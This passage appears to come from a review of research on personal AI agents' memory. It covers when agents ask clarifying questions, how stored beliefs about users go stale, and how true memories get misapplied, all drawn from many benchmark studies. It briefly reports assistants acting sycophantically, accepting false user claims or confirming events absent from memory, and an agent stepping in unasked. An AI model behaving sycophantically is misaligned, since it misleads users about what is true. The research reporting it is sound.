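With this phase, Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Claude Opus 5 did without it. The model could evidently find most of the missing details once it had to look for them before starting, but it tended to carry on when it was already tapping through a booking form.

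The improvement came with many more unnecessary questions. Sonnet asked about 67 more of the ask-only details, but its needless requests rose from 19 to 130. Qwen had a better ratio, asking about 54 more ask-only details with 40 more needless requests. Sonnet's extra questions also didn't improve its score on the inferable details, which stayed at about 74%. If it was asking about details in the log, they were presumably ones it would have got right anyway.

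Whether the extra phase is worthwhile depends on how much the user minds questions, as in the cost rule. With it, Sonnet got 19 more tasks fully correct and made 178 more requests, or about nine requests per additional correct task. For Qwen the figure was about eight. The phase suits a user who would rather answer nine questions than have one more errand go wrong, and many people would probably feel that way about flights but not about groceries. These figures somewhat understate the benefit, because they leave out details corrected in tasks that still failed for another reason.

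Training might produce a better balance than a prompt does. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to judge the value of clarification and tests it on IN3, a set of vague and complete instructions. The agent asked a question on 85.6% of the vague ones. Across both kinds, it decided correctly whether to ask 83.95% of the time, the best result among the methods compared. Methods that asked equally often on vague instructions could differ a lot in how often they decided correctly overall, so the rate of asking is a poor measure of judgment. However, IN3 includes no user history, so it tests whether the agent recognizes that something is missing, but not whether it can work out if the user's past already supplies it.

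### Failures to clarify in KnowU-Bench

Agents showed the same weakness in KnowU-Bench, the Android test by Chen and colleagues in which they had to use behavior logs to order lunch. The test's four invented users are a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. When instructions were clear, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best agent in the main comparison, completed 94.4% of easy tasks and 70.8% of hard ones. On hard tasks that depended on the user's preferences, it succeeded 44.2% of the time, and no open model reached 12%.

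Sonnet 4.6 failed on 48 of the 86 personalized tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute 32 of these failures (66.7%) to insufficient clarification and 13 (27.1%) to satisfying only some of the user's preferences. Two came from trouble with the phone's interface, and only one (2.1%) from misreading a preference.

KnowU-Bench doesn't label which details the logs could have supplied, so its results don't show that the agent understands its users and just needs to ask more. When an agent orders the wrong lunch without asking, either a question or a better reading of the logs might have prevented the mistake. Some of the 32 failures may therefore be missed inferences in iPrefBench's terms.

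Asking more often wasn't enough by itself. Sonnet 4.6 asked 0.4 questions per personalized task. Seed 2.0 Pro, a model from ByteDance, asked about twice as many but succeeded on fewer tasks. Sonnet often came close to full success, with an average score of 0.80 out of 1 on the hard personalized tasks. An agent can fall just short if, for example, it finds out that the user avoids spicy food and has a favorite delivery app but then goes over their budget.

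In 64 further tasks, the agent gets no instruction and has to decide whether to do something, propose it or stay quiet. Sonnet 4.6 failed on 20 of these, and in 12 of those failures it stepped in when it should have left things alone. The same model asked too little when it did have a request, and both mistakes come from acting on a guess about what the user wants.

Chen and colleagues also compared giving agents the full logs with giving them entries picked by a search. They tested three small models on the personalized tasks and the tasks without instructions combined. When the logs contained only relevant entries, Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded on 20.4% of tasks with the search and 13.6% with the full logs. UI-Venus-1.5-8B did slightly better with the full logs, at 15.6% compared with 13.7% with the search. Chen and colleagues conclude that the best way to supply a history depends on the model.

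The figures are weak evidence for this, though it may be true. When given full logs, all three models did better after the researchers added irrelevant entries, and UI-Venus gained almost five points. Irrelevant entries shouldn't help a model choose a lunch, so differences of this size may well be due to chance. The results also don't cover larger models, which can read a long log more reliably.

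### When the user has to spell it out

An agent can finish a task well and still make the user specify most of it. *π-BENCH* (2026) measures this with 100 tasks for five simulated professionals, including a pharmacist and a law trainee. Each professional has 20 sessions with the agent, and files and decisions from one session can matter in later ones. The tasks have hidden requirements, such as a file-naming convention the user chose weeks earlier. If the agent neither meets a requirement nor asks about it, the simulated user eventually states it.

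The test sorts each requirement by how it came to light, and one of its labels is easy to misread. "Completed" means that the agent met the requirement without the user stating it, which is what inference usually means. "Inferred" means that the agent asked a specific question and the user answered. "Provided" means that the user had to bring it up. The proactivity score is

$$\text{Proactivity} = \frac{\text{completed} + \text{inferred}}{\text{all hidden requirements}}$$

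An agent that asked a precise question about every requirement would score 100%, the same as one that remembered them all and asked nothing. The score therefore measures how much the user has to volunteer, not how many questions memory saves. It also doesn't penalize needless questions, although a vague "anything else?" earns no credit.

The researchers tested what earlier sessions contribute by running the final task from each group of closely linked tasks without the group's earlier sessions. Averaged over three models, proactivity fell by 9.5 points and completeness (the share of the task's checklist that the agent satisfied) fell by 2.5. GPT-5.4's proactivity fell the most, from 78.5% to 64.9%.

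Completeness hardly changed because the simulated user stated the requirements when the history was missing. Measuring only the finished work would have missed most of the benefit of the earlier sessions. The effect is probably larger here than for ordinary requests, since the designers built these groups so that later tasks depend on earlier ones.

Models with similar checklist scores can also differ widely in proactivity. Kimi K2.5 satisfied 61.6% of the checklist items and GPT-5.4 satisfied 65.6%, but their proactivity scores were 43.1% and 67.0%, so Kimi's users had to explain much more to get similar work. The gap between checklist score and proactivity was widest in a group of legal tasks about handing over a case, where agents satisfied 84.1% of the checklist but scored 38.1% on proactivity. They could draft the document, but often left the user to point out that materials were missing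 or that someone had to follow up.

Depending on the model, agents met 44% to 63% of the hidden requirements without asking and learned another 8% to 12% by asking. The user had to state the remaining 26% to 47%. As in iPrefBench, an agent that didn't infer a detail usually didn't ask about it either.

### Knowing the preference and still choosing wrong

Better memory alone wouldn't fix all of this. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on delivery orders, local services and travel for 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences between them. The preferences appear only indirectly, in conversations and records of browsing and buying, and some change between tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average success rate, 50.3%, when it could read the full history, but it succeeded in all four attempts on only 33.7% of the tasks.

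Some tasks depend on a fact about the current situation that neither the request nor the memory contains. The agent has to ask the user or look it up before it can apply the right preference. Claude models averaged 46.0 on tasks that needed only personalization but 27.4 on these, and DeepSeek's models dropped from 44.1 to 27.8. This fits the low recall in iPrefBench, although here the agent could sometimes have looked up the missing fact instead of asking.

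The researchers also gave the agents a correct list of the preferences that mattered for each task. Scores rose, but only to 51.2 for Claude and 52.7 for DeepSeek, so even with perfect memory the agents would have gotten nearly half of the tasks wrong. They had trouble weighing several preferences at once and applying them consistently. When they worked from the histories instead of the list, they often ignored the user's tastes and picked a popular or highly rated item.

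VitaBench 2.0 shows less about how agents handle changing preferences than its design suggests. Success rates fell as users' histories grew, but longer histories contain both more preference changes and more text to read, and the results don't separate the effects of the two. The ten iPrefBench tasks with a recent preference change are a more direct test, but a very small one.

### Questions put to real people

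All four of these tests use a language model in place of the user. Such a model can answer accurately. Ning and colleagues checked 89 of their simulated user's replies and found only three faulty ones. But a simulated user doesn't get tired of questions, and it has an exact answer for every ask-only detail, while a real user might not know yet who is coming. It also never volunteers anything, so the agent never gets a reply like the earlier "six of us, it's my mother's birthday".

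Precision only partly makes up for the lack of an annoyance measure. It penalizes needless questions, but a question about coffee on a quiet afternoon counts the same as one that interrupts a meeting. It is also based on the assumption that every user wants to be asked about every ask-only detail. In Li and colleagues' test of interaction preferences, some users want no questions at all. For them, the agent is right to pick a defensible default and carry on, even without telling them what it assumed. iPrefBench would count this as a silent guess.

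Real people tend to answer only a few questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), 76 people described a photograph to an assistant, which then tried to recreate it with an image generator. The assistant could ask up to 15 questions, and participants could stop answering whenever they liked. Over 456 rounds, participants answered a median of three questions per round, even though the researchers had offered a bonus for good results.

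Participants answered fewer questions when the model asked better ones. They worked with an ordinary small model in half of the rounds and with a version trained to ask about the most important details in the other half. They answered 4.90 questions per round with the ordinary model and 2.81 with the trained one, and the trained model's images came closer to the photograph. Its questions were about 21 words longer and drew longer answers, but its rounds still took less time, 440 seconds compared with 534.

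Tests with a simulated impatient user had not predicted this. Pranav M R and colleagues had built a simulated user who stopped after a randomly chosen number of questions, however good the questions were. They suggest that real people stop once they feel they have said enough, which depends on what the assistant has already asked. Training the assistant with the impatient simulated user didn't help either. In tests with impatient simulated users, the assistant trained with a patient one recovered 69.1% of the missing details, compared with 65.9% for the assistant trained with an impatient one.

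Sonnet averaged about 1.7 requests per task in its clarification phase, fewer than the three answers these participants typically gave. But the participants were paid, worked on one image at a time, and could see the photograph. Someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day would face about 17 requests, more than half of them unnecessary.

Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study answered two questions before getting a recommendation. They rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. Afterwards, they asked for changes based on their own preferences on 11% of responses, compared with 19% for people who hadn't answered any questions, so the questions replaced some later corrections. But as described earlier, they also checked the recommendations less well, accepting 52% of the faulty ones unchanged, compared with 39% without questions.

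Those were good questions, though, because the researchers had generated 54 and kept the 18 that seemed most likely to affect the recommendation. The assistants in both studies also had no memory of the participants, so no participant had to repeat something an assistant already had on file. Inference is meant to keep an assistant from asking questions about things it already knows, and a person who has booked the same restaurant eleven times may be much less patient with them.

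## When a stored belief is no longer true

An assistant with eleven bookings on file can skip a question only if those bookings still reflect what the user wants. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) describes a user who says they enjoy cycling to work every day and asks for gear recommendations, and the assistant stores a memory of the commute. Months later, the user mentions breaking a leg at basketball and asks how to recover. They don't mention cycling, and nothing they say explicitly contradicts the old memory. But if they then ask for a commute plan, the assistant shouldn't suggest cycling.

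A *stale memory* is a stored belief about the user that was once true and no longer is. In the few iPrefBench tasks where a preference changed, the log contained the new behavior, such as Jordan's recent bike rides, but in this case no record shows how the user now gets to work. Venkatachary gives a more painful example from Google's Personal Intelligence. Gemini may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left, even though the breakup might be obvious to anyone who read their email.

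### Two kinds of implicit conflict

Chao and colleagues use the term *implicit conflict* for cases where new evidence invalidates an old belief and nobody has said so. Suppose an old message $m_o$ supports the value $v_o(a)$ for some attribute $a$ of the user, such as how they commute. A later message $m_n$ creates a conflict if, combined with general knowledge $\mathcal{K}$, it implies that the old value no longer holds:

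$$m_n \models_{\mathcal{K}} \neg v_o(a)$$

The conflict is implicit only if no message since $m_o$ has openly negated or corrected the old value. A message such as "I no longer cycle" would make it explicit.

In a *co-referential* conflict, both messages are about the same attribute. For example, a user who once said they live in Seattle now mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a *propagated* conflict, the new message changes one attribute, which undermines a belief about another. For example, a broken leg changes the user's physical condition, so the belief that they cycle to work may no longer hold. The agent has to infer on its own that people with broken legs don't cycle.

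That step is safe for a broken leg, but others are less certain. In another of the propagated examples, a user who had got used to life in Portland mentions that dry heat drove a bark scorpion into their boot. The agent is meant to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user could also be on vacation in Arizona, so an agent that changed someone's home city on this kind of evidence would sometimes be wrong.

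### What STALE found

STALE has 400 scenarios, 200 of each kind. A language model wrote the pairs of messages, and human experts reviewed and edited them. Chao and colleagues then expanded each message into a conversation and placed the two conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

Each scenario has three questions, for a total of 1,200. The first is whether the user still commutes by bike. The second is a request based on the old belief, for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is a request for this week's commute plan that mentions neither the bike nor the leg. This last question is the closest to a personal agent's ordinary work, because the agent has to act on the new situation without any hint that something has changed.

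The table shows the percentage of correct responses, averaged over the two kinds of conflict. The first four rows are models that read the history directly. The others are memory systems running on GPT-4o-mini, and CUPMem is Chao and colleagues' own prototype.

| System | Notices the belief is outdated | Rejects the outdated premise | Acts on the new state | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
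| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 10.3 | 0.5 | 14.3 | 8.3 |
| Zep | 6.5 | 0.5 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, the highest of the plain models. On every test, it did worse on propagated conflicts, where a change to one attribute makes a belief about another outdated. It detected 69% of outdated beliefs in these cases, compared with 92% when both messages concerned the same attribute. Of the five existing memory systems in the study, only LightMem clearly beat GPT-4o-mini without a memory system.

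Nearly every system accepted the outdated premise. This may be partly because models tend to do what they are asked. A model asked for a bike maintenance plan will tend to write one, and the bike may well need it. The weakness has persisted in newer models. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, ran STALE with Claude Sonnet 5, which rejected only 17% of the outdated premises. The model worked from excerpts selected by a search, so in some cases it may not have seen the update.

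### Why a search finds the old memory first

A request for a commute plan resembles an old note about commuting more than a later note about a basketball injury, so a search by similarity favors the outdated memory. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem and found that the old evidence ranked first for 88.2% of direct questions and the update for 5.2%. For open-ended requests, which don't name the old belief, the figures were 25.5% and 20.2%.

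An assistant can retrieve an old memory instead of the newer one even when both are about the same thing. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) gives the example of a runner who tells an assistant that their best 5K time is 27:12, and months later mentions in passing that they beat it with 25:50. The earlier message states the time directly, so it is a better match for the question "what's my 5K best?"

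Similarity search can't separate old statements from new ones when their wording is similar. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. The search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions, which is roughly what random choice would give, since the store held about two versions of each fact.

Taking the two best matches and putting the newer one first raised the share of top results that were current to 92.5%. But the outdated version usually stayed among the results, where it could still mislead the model that read them. Murshed compared two systems that put the same statement first for every question, one of which had kept all the old versions. When no dates were shown, accuracy with the old versions present was 29.5 points lower for one model and 65.6 points lower for another.

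Overwriting the old version removes this problem, but the system has to recognize that two statements describe the same fact. A method that matched full names got 97.2% right when every statement included the full name, but 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. None of these fixes would help with the broken leg, because the injury and the commute are different facts.

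### Why finding the update isn't enough

LightMem's search returned the update among its top 20 results for 67.8% of the open-ended requests, but LightMem still failed on 78.6% of those requests. Part of the problem arose when it stored the update. In 60.5% of cases, LightMem found the old entry among the three memories most related to the new one, but it classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing revision. Both versions then stayed in memory with equal standing, and the model had to work out which was current while writing a commute plan.

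Models that read the full history seem to have a similar problem. In two Qwen models, Chao and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. They found little sign that the models connected the new conversation with the old one before reaching the question. Correct answers were associated with more attention to the new conversation relative to the old, but this doesn't show that the attention caused them.

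Checking the answer before the user sees it often fails too, and Sun and He explain why. A plan that reads "leave at 8:10 and take the river path" never states that the user cycles. They define a draft $d$ as depending on an attribute if changing the user's value for that attribute would change the substance of the draft. The attributes the draft mentions are only some of those it depends on:

$$\mathrm{Dep}_{\text{stated}}(d) \subseteq \mathrm{Dep}(d)$$

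A checker that lists the claims in a draft and compares each with memory works less well for open-ended requests. As the checker, GPT-5.5 caught the outdated belief in every case where the question itself contained it, in 88% of cases for direct questions, and in 38% for open-ended requests. Giving it examples or asking it to reason step by step lowered the rate for open-ended requests to 13%.

### Revising old memories when the news arrives

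CUPMem tries to settle the matter as soon as the user mentions the injury. It files memories under a fixed scheme of domains, each with smaller slots. When a new conversation comes in, it extracts possible changes $\Delta_t$, such as the broken leg, and gathers the older memories that these might affect:

$$C_t = \{\, i \in \mathcal{A}_{t-1} : z_i \in \mathrm{Direct}(\Delta_t) \cup \mathrm{Affected}(\Delta_t) \,\} \cup \mathrm{Global}_k(\Delta_t, \mathcal{A}_{t-1})$$

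Here $\mathcal{A}_{t-1}$ is the set of active memories and $z_i$ is the slot that holds memory $i$. "Direct" covers the slots the news is about, and "Affected" covers those a model predicts the news could change, so news of an injury can bring in the commute slot. The last term adds a limited number of memories from a search across all of them.

A model then labels each gathered memory "keep," "retire," "replace" or "unknown." When a request arrives, the assistant may treat only active memories as current. Retired ones serve as history, and a slot marked unknown stops the assistant from falling back on the old default. "Unknown" is probably the right label for the commute, because the injury rules out the bike without showing whether the user now takes the bus or works from home. The assistant could previously infer this detail, but now it has to ask.

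CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0% with the same GPT-4o-mini model. It gained most on outdated premises, which it could block because it had already retired the beliefs behind them. Its 37.5% on open-ended requests is much less impressive, since Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 63% without a memory system. Retiring the cycling memory keeps the bike out of the plan, but the assistant must still take the user's leg into account when it considers a fifteen-minute walk to the station.

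Every STALE scenario contains a real change, so a system that treated memories as outdated too readily would lose little on this test but could be maddening to use.

Recent models still struggle to decide which memories to delete. In *DyadMem*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a correct set of existing memories and correct notes on the latest conversation, then had them choose which entries to delete and which to add. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro had the best F1 score for deletions, 41.0 out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.4. The same models had much less trouble using correct memories than maintaining them. When given the right memories, they answered 79% to 96% of questions correctly.

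### Tracing which memories depend on which

Each time CUPMem receives new information, it works out which memories might be affected. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) instead stores the dependencies between memories as links. For example, an agent might remember that a user lives in Sydney, make an assumption about their commute based on that, and use the assumption to recommend a gym. If the user then moves to San Francisco, PACMI marks the Sydney memory as "superseded" and follows the links from it, changing the commute assumption to "needs verification" and the gym recommendation to "historical only". Memories that aren't linked to the Sydney memory stay "active", even if they are worded similarly to it.

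The idea goes back to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion when a reason no longer held. PACMI instead uses a language model to judge whether a new sentence updates an old one. Before the assistant answers a question, PACMI also checks whether the question assumes an outdated fact. If so, PACMI gives the model both the old fact and the current one.

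On a test with 100 cases and 300 questions, PACMI answered 99% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. The whole difference came from questions with an outdated premise, where PACMI scored 97% and the alternative scored 71%.

The tracing improved the answers only a little. Without it, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Removing the premise check had a much larger effect, raising errors from 3 to 50 on the 100 questions with an outdated premise. Tracing may have helped so little because the test was small. Each case had six old memories and one new piece of evidence, and the model saw five of these seven items, so it could usually work out the consequences without tracing. Tracing might matter much more in a memory with thousands of entries.

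A bigger limitation is that human annotators supplied the links. In practice, the system would have to record that cycling to work depends on having two healthy legs, and nothing in a conversation about cycling gear would prompt it to. Wang and colleagues say that finding such links in raw memory text is an unsolved problem. They suggest testing how well PACMI works when a model supplies the links, or when some links are wrong.

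### Repairing the answer afterwards

Sun and He's system, StateAuditor, leaves the memory unchanged and corrects the answer. In their example, a user who has moved from Seattle to Austin asks for weekend ideas, and the assistant drafts an answer that relies on Seattle. Meanwhile, StateAuditor searches the history for statements that seem to describe changes in the user's life, whether or not they resemble the request, and for earlier statements that these may replace.

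It then checks the draft in two ways. First, it lists the beliefs that the question and the draft express. Second, it uses memory to build a timeline of the user's attributes and tests whether the substance of the draft fits the current value of each. This second check can reveal an unstated dependence on Seattle.

Next, a model proposes specific changes, such as "Seattle → Austin", and quotes an old and a new statement as evidence. Ordinary code checks that each quotation matches a single entry in memory and that the new statement came later. If a change passes, the assistant rewrites the answer and briefly acknowledges the change. If the user's current situation is unclear, the assistant answers and then asks the user to clarify.

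The code can't determine whether the new statement replaces the old one. When Sun and He tested it with deliberately bad proposals, it rejected all 900 with wrong dates, ungrounded quotations or broken reasoning paths. It accepted all 290 in which the later statement was genuine but didn't make the earlier one outdated.

With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, the overall score on STALE was 39.5% without repair, 68.6% with an earlier version of StateAuditor and 73.6% with the final version. On open-ended requests alone, the scores were 56.3%, 66.3% and 78.0%. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the proposed changes, scored 69.2% overall, so the improvement from the earlier version to the final one didn't come merely from extra computation.

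The gains were less clear in other tests. Sun and He also adapted *HorizonBench* (2026), in which life events change the user's preferences. StateAuditor raised accuracy from 30.8% to 45.8%, but the control reached 41.7%. The memory in this test also already listed each change. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, StateAuditor brought no improvement.

An auditor that looks for outdated beliefs can also change answers that were already fine. Across 237 cases with no relevant change, StateAuditor wrongly made a repair in only seven. But it rewrote about 80% of the answers in such cases, mostly by adding a question to confirm something about the user. Model judges rated between 56% and 94% of these questions unnecessary. Limiting the system to repairs cut the rewriting to 3% and lowered the STALE score only to 72.3%. The lower score is worth accepting for an agent that uses memory to spare the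 user questions. Checking still adds about five seconds to an answer on average.

### When the leg heals

When a user moves from Seattle to Portland, the change is permanent as far as the agent can tell, and the old address is useful only as history. But when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg, the agent should suspend the cycling memory and have some way to restore it, because a broken leg usually heals. The user may well be cycling again in a few months, and an agent that deleted the memory will have lost the route, the departure time and the preference for cycling.

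Overwriting an old belief can remove information an agent needs to answer questions about the past or undo a mistaken update. In Wang and colleagues' test, a system that let a model rewrite memories in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI, which keeps the old text, answered all of them correctly. Qin and Lu's system also keeps each replaced value and links it to the new one. If a client raises a budget from $30,000 to $50,000 and later says that was a mistake, the system follows the link back and restores $30,000. In their test of such retractions, it recovered the earlier value every time, while a system that overwrites old values never did.

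However, the injury was real, so a healed leg isn't a retraction. The agent also needs a link from one attribute, the leg, to another, the commute. PACMI's links could represent this, but each of its test cases contains just one piece of new evidence, so none includes a recovery.

Some temporary states have an end date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that keeps ChatGPT's memory current. When a trip ends, the process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and ChatGPT goes back to suggesting restaurants near the user's home. Without this update, a user back in California who wants takeout might get a list of places open at 5 a.m. in Singapore.

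Where there is no date, a system has to estimate how long a fact will last. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, generated 909 artificial user histories in which today's lunch stays valid for days and a profession for months or years. What a fact was about explained only 36% of the variation in how long it lasted, because the same fact can be lasting for one user and passing for another. Their system stores memories in the weights of a small add-on to the model and lets them weaken over time. After $\Delta t$ days, it multiplies the weights that hold a memory by

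$$e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is larger for facts it expects to last. The system scored 0.56 out of 1 for recalling facts while they were valid and answering "unknown" afterwards, compared with 0.50 for a memory based on retrieval.

Letting a memory fade works well for the injury, since the agent can eventually stop planning around it without being told. It could work badly for the cycling, because a system that strengthens a routine each time it recurs will record no rides for months and may forget the commute just as the user starts cycling again.

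Short-lived preferences cause similar errors. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) includes a test of preferences that have expired, such as a burst of interest around an event. The best system, GPT-5.5 with a text memory, scored 79.9% but still used the outdated preference 25.7% of the time. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant that tries to prevent this when it writes the memory. If a user says "only sixty dollars tonight", the assistant applies that limit to tonight's order and keeps their usual forty-dollar limit in their profile. Only an explicit correction can replace a record in the profile. This protects lasting preferences from one-off exceptions, but it would also leave the cycling memory unchanged after the injury, since the user never corrects it.

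The user may never say that the leg has healed, either. The agent has good reason to restore the memory if they mention a weekend ride or one appears in their activity history. If neither happens and they ask for a commute plan three months later, the agent should ask whether they are cycling again. Because the old routine is still on file, the user only has to confirm that they are.

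## When a true memory is applied where it does not belong

Once the user confirms that they are cycling to work again, the agent's memory of the commute is accurate, but using it can still make an answer worse. For example, the agent might suggest a bike route when the user asks how their mother should get to the airport.

*Over-personalization* means using a true memory where it is irrelevant, unwanted or out of place. Updating the memory doesn't fix the problem, because the memory is already correct. This also differs from the golf photos example, where the agent misread the user's tastes from the start.

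Some requests don't call for personal information. In one test question from *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Other requests concern someone else, as when a vegetarian orders dinner for a guest who eats meat. Others are exceptions to a preference the user still holds. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for music to help them sleep. A search for memories about music returns that preference, and the assistant may then recommend fast tracks.

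An agent can mix people up even when its memory distinguishes between them. In a small test in *HabitusMem* (2026), a user mentions buying jasmine tea as a birthday present for their sister. Every stored memory recorded that the tea was a gift, but the agent gave the expected answer in none of ten cases with one model and in one of ten with another. The user had also expressed an interest of their own earlier, so counting the tea among their tastes wasn't absurd. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes a similar error in a shared decision, where an agent turned one user's personal way of deciding into advice for the whole group.

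### What memory does to ordinary answers

Hu and colleagues built their 1,700 test questions around 20 speakers from LoCoMo, the collection of long conversations. They distinguish three faults. *Irrelevance* is bringing in personal details that the question doesn't need. Some of these questions are bait, because they resemble the user's interests without being about the user. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth, for example by accepting a false claim or confirming an event that isn't in memory. *Repetition* is giving much the same answer to different questions, which they score as

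$$S = 1 - \bar{s}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity between the embeddings of the answers. This is a crude measure, since a low-salt diet ought to show up in every recipe.

The table gives GPT-4o-mini's scores out of 100, where higher means less over-personalization. The sycophancy column averages three kinds of question.

| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Bait | Repetition | Sycophancy | Overall |
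|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 | 77.6 | 83.1 |
| Plain retrieval | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 36.3 | 56.0 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 56.0 | 39.2 | 46.3 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 54.7 | 35.7 | 41.9 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 35.9 | 40.5 |

Adding memory lowered every tested model's overall score, by 26.2% to 61.1%. Part of this drop is unavoidable. An assistant with no memory has nothing personal to bring in, so it gets nearly full marks on the irrelevance questions without exercising any judgment, but it also can't handle requests that need memory, such as booking a user's usual restaurant. The fall in the sycophancy score is more worrying, because a user's hobbies don't affect whether a claim is true.

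Better recall was partly associated with worse restraint. MemOS answered 77.9% of LoCoMo's own memory questions correctly, compared with 48.7% for plain retrieval, but it over-personalized more. Mem0 doesn't fit this pattern, because it answered only 6.1% correctly and still over-personalized more than plain retrieval. That 6.1% is suspiciously low, though, since Mem0 did far better on the same conversations when Luo and colleagues ran it with a stronger model.

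Hu and colleagues trace the problem to two steps. The memory systems returned entries even for questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed, when they should have returned nothing. The models then gave the retrieved memories, on average, more than twice as much attention as the question itself, after adjusting for length. As with the attention measurements on outdated beliefs, this fits the results but doesn't prove that attention caused the bad answers. The bait questions show why better searching wouldn't be enough. The memories that MemU retrieved for them were on average about 80% similar to the question, so a search based on similarity would likely return them.

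### Leaks from one part of life into another

Many assistants give the model a list of memories in every conversation instead of searching for relevant ones. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in this setup, with 4 to 16 memories per user. The paper defines *cross-domain leakage* as a memory from one area of life distorting an answer in another, such as school experiences affecting a medical answer. On 200 requests designed to provoke this, the median model failed 53% of the time, with rates ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3.

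These figures overstate how often users would run into the problem. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and requests that make models fail, and they counted a request as failed if any of three attempts failed. When they gave each request another user's memories instead, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. So leakage depends heavily on an apparent link between the memory and the request, often a broad shared theme. In another group of cases, the error was applying the user's traits to other people, as an agent would if it ordered the vegetarian's guest a lentil curry. Models failed 45.1% of the time on those cases.

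The test also has 100 requests where memory is needed. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to make full use of a helpful memory on only 2% of these, though it leaked on 18% of the leakage requests. GPT-4o leaked less, at 13%, but failed to make full use of helpful memories 53% of the time, presumably because it used memory less in general. The two failure rates were only weakly related across models, so a model doesn't have to ignore what it remembers about its user to avoid leaks.

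### Ignore, support or dominate

Feng and colleagues describe three ways an assistant can handle a preference: *ignore* it, let it *support* the answer alongside general suggestions, or let it *dominate*, so that the answer contains only what fits it. Suppose the user likes Italian food. If they ask for a Thai restaurant's opening hours, the assistant should ignore the preference. If they ask "where could I eat near the hotel?", the preference should probably support the answer, with a couple of Italian places among the others. If they say "find me my kind of place", it should dominate.

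They gave people and models one preference and one request at a time. The table shows how often each made the right choice.

| | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

When the right choice was to ignore the preference, the models were wrong 62% to 94% of the time, even though they were instructed to judge whether it applied. People were wrong 14% of the time, so some of these cases are debatable. When there were several preferences to judge at once, people got every one right in 73% of cases, while no model did so in more than 6%.

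In their written answers, the models rarely left out a preference that mattered. They mostly erred by restricting the answer to the user's tastes or padding it with personal suggestions nobody needed. Feng and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. The three large models fit this pattern, but the small Qwen model did worst of all, and four models are too few to establish a trend.

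### Recognizing an exception and then missing it

Newer models can often identify an exception to a user's preference without acting on it. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations in which the user's preference and request stay the same and only the circumstances change, such as who is coming along or how much money is left. The preference should guide the answer in one situation but not the other.

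When Claude Opus 5 chose from four prepared replies, it got both situations right in 66.4% of pairs. When it wrote its own answers, it got both right in only 9.3% of pairs and used the preference in both situations in 88.7%. GPT-6 Astra got both right in 17.9% of pairs when writing its own answers, and the eight models ranged from 3.6% to 18.3%.

In one pair, someone at a market asks which coffee to get, and their stored preference is to drink only hand-poured, single-origin coffee. In the second situation, their wristband has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Opus 5 picked the urn coffee from the prepared replies, but in its own answer it advised the user to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later. Lu and colleagues count this as a failure, but a person who drinks *only* hand-poured coffee might well agree with Opus, and the low scores may include other cases like this.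 Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that covered both possibilities, such as recommending one thing for someone alone and another for company, though many users would find such an answer good.

Even so, the gap between choosing a reply and writing one is too large for a few debatable cases to explain. A model choosing among prepared replies can see the option of setting the preference aside, but a personal agent has to come up with that option itself.

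### Holding back with sensitive facts

Some memories are unwelcome even when they are relevant to the request. *PersonaMem-v3* gives the example of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's earlier interest in cosmetic surgery. Its tests of whether an assistant holds back personal information include general questions that don't need it, questions from users who have recently been through something like a divorce or a miscarriage, and situations where personal details would be awkward or the user has asked the assistant to leave them out.

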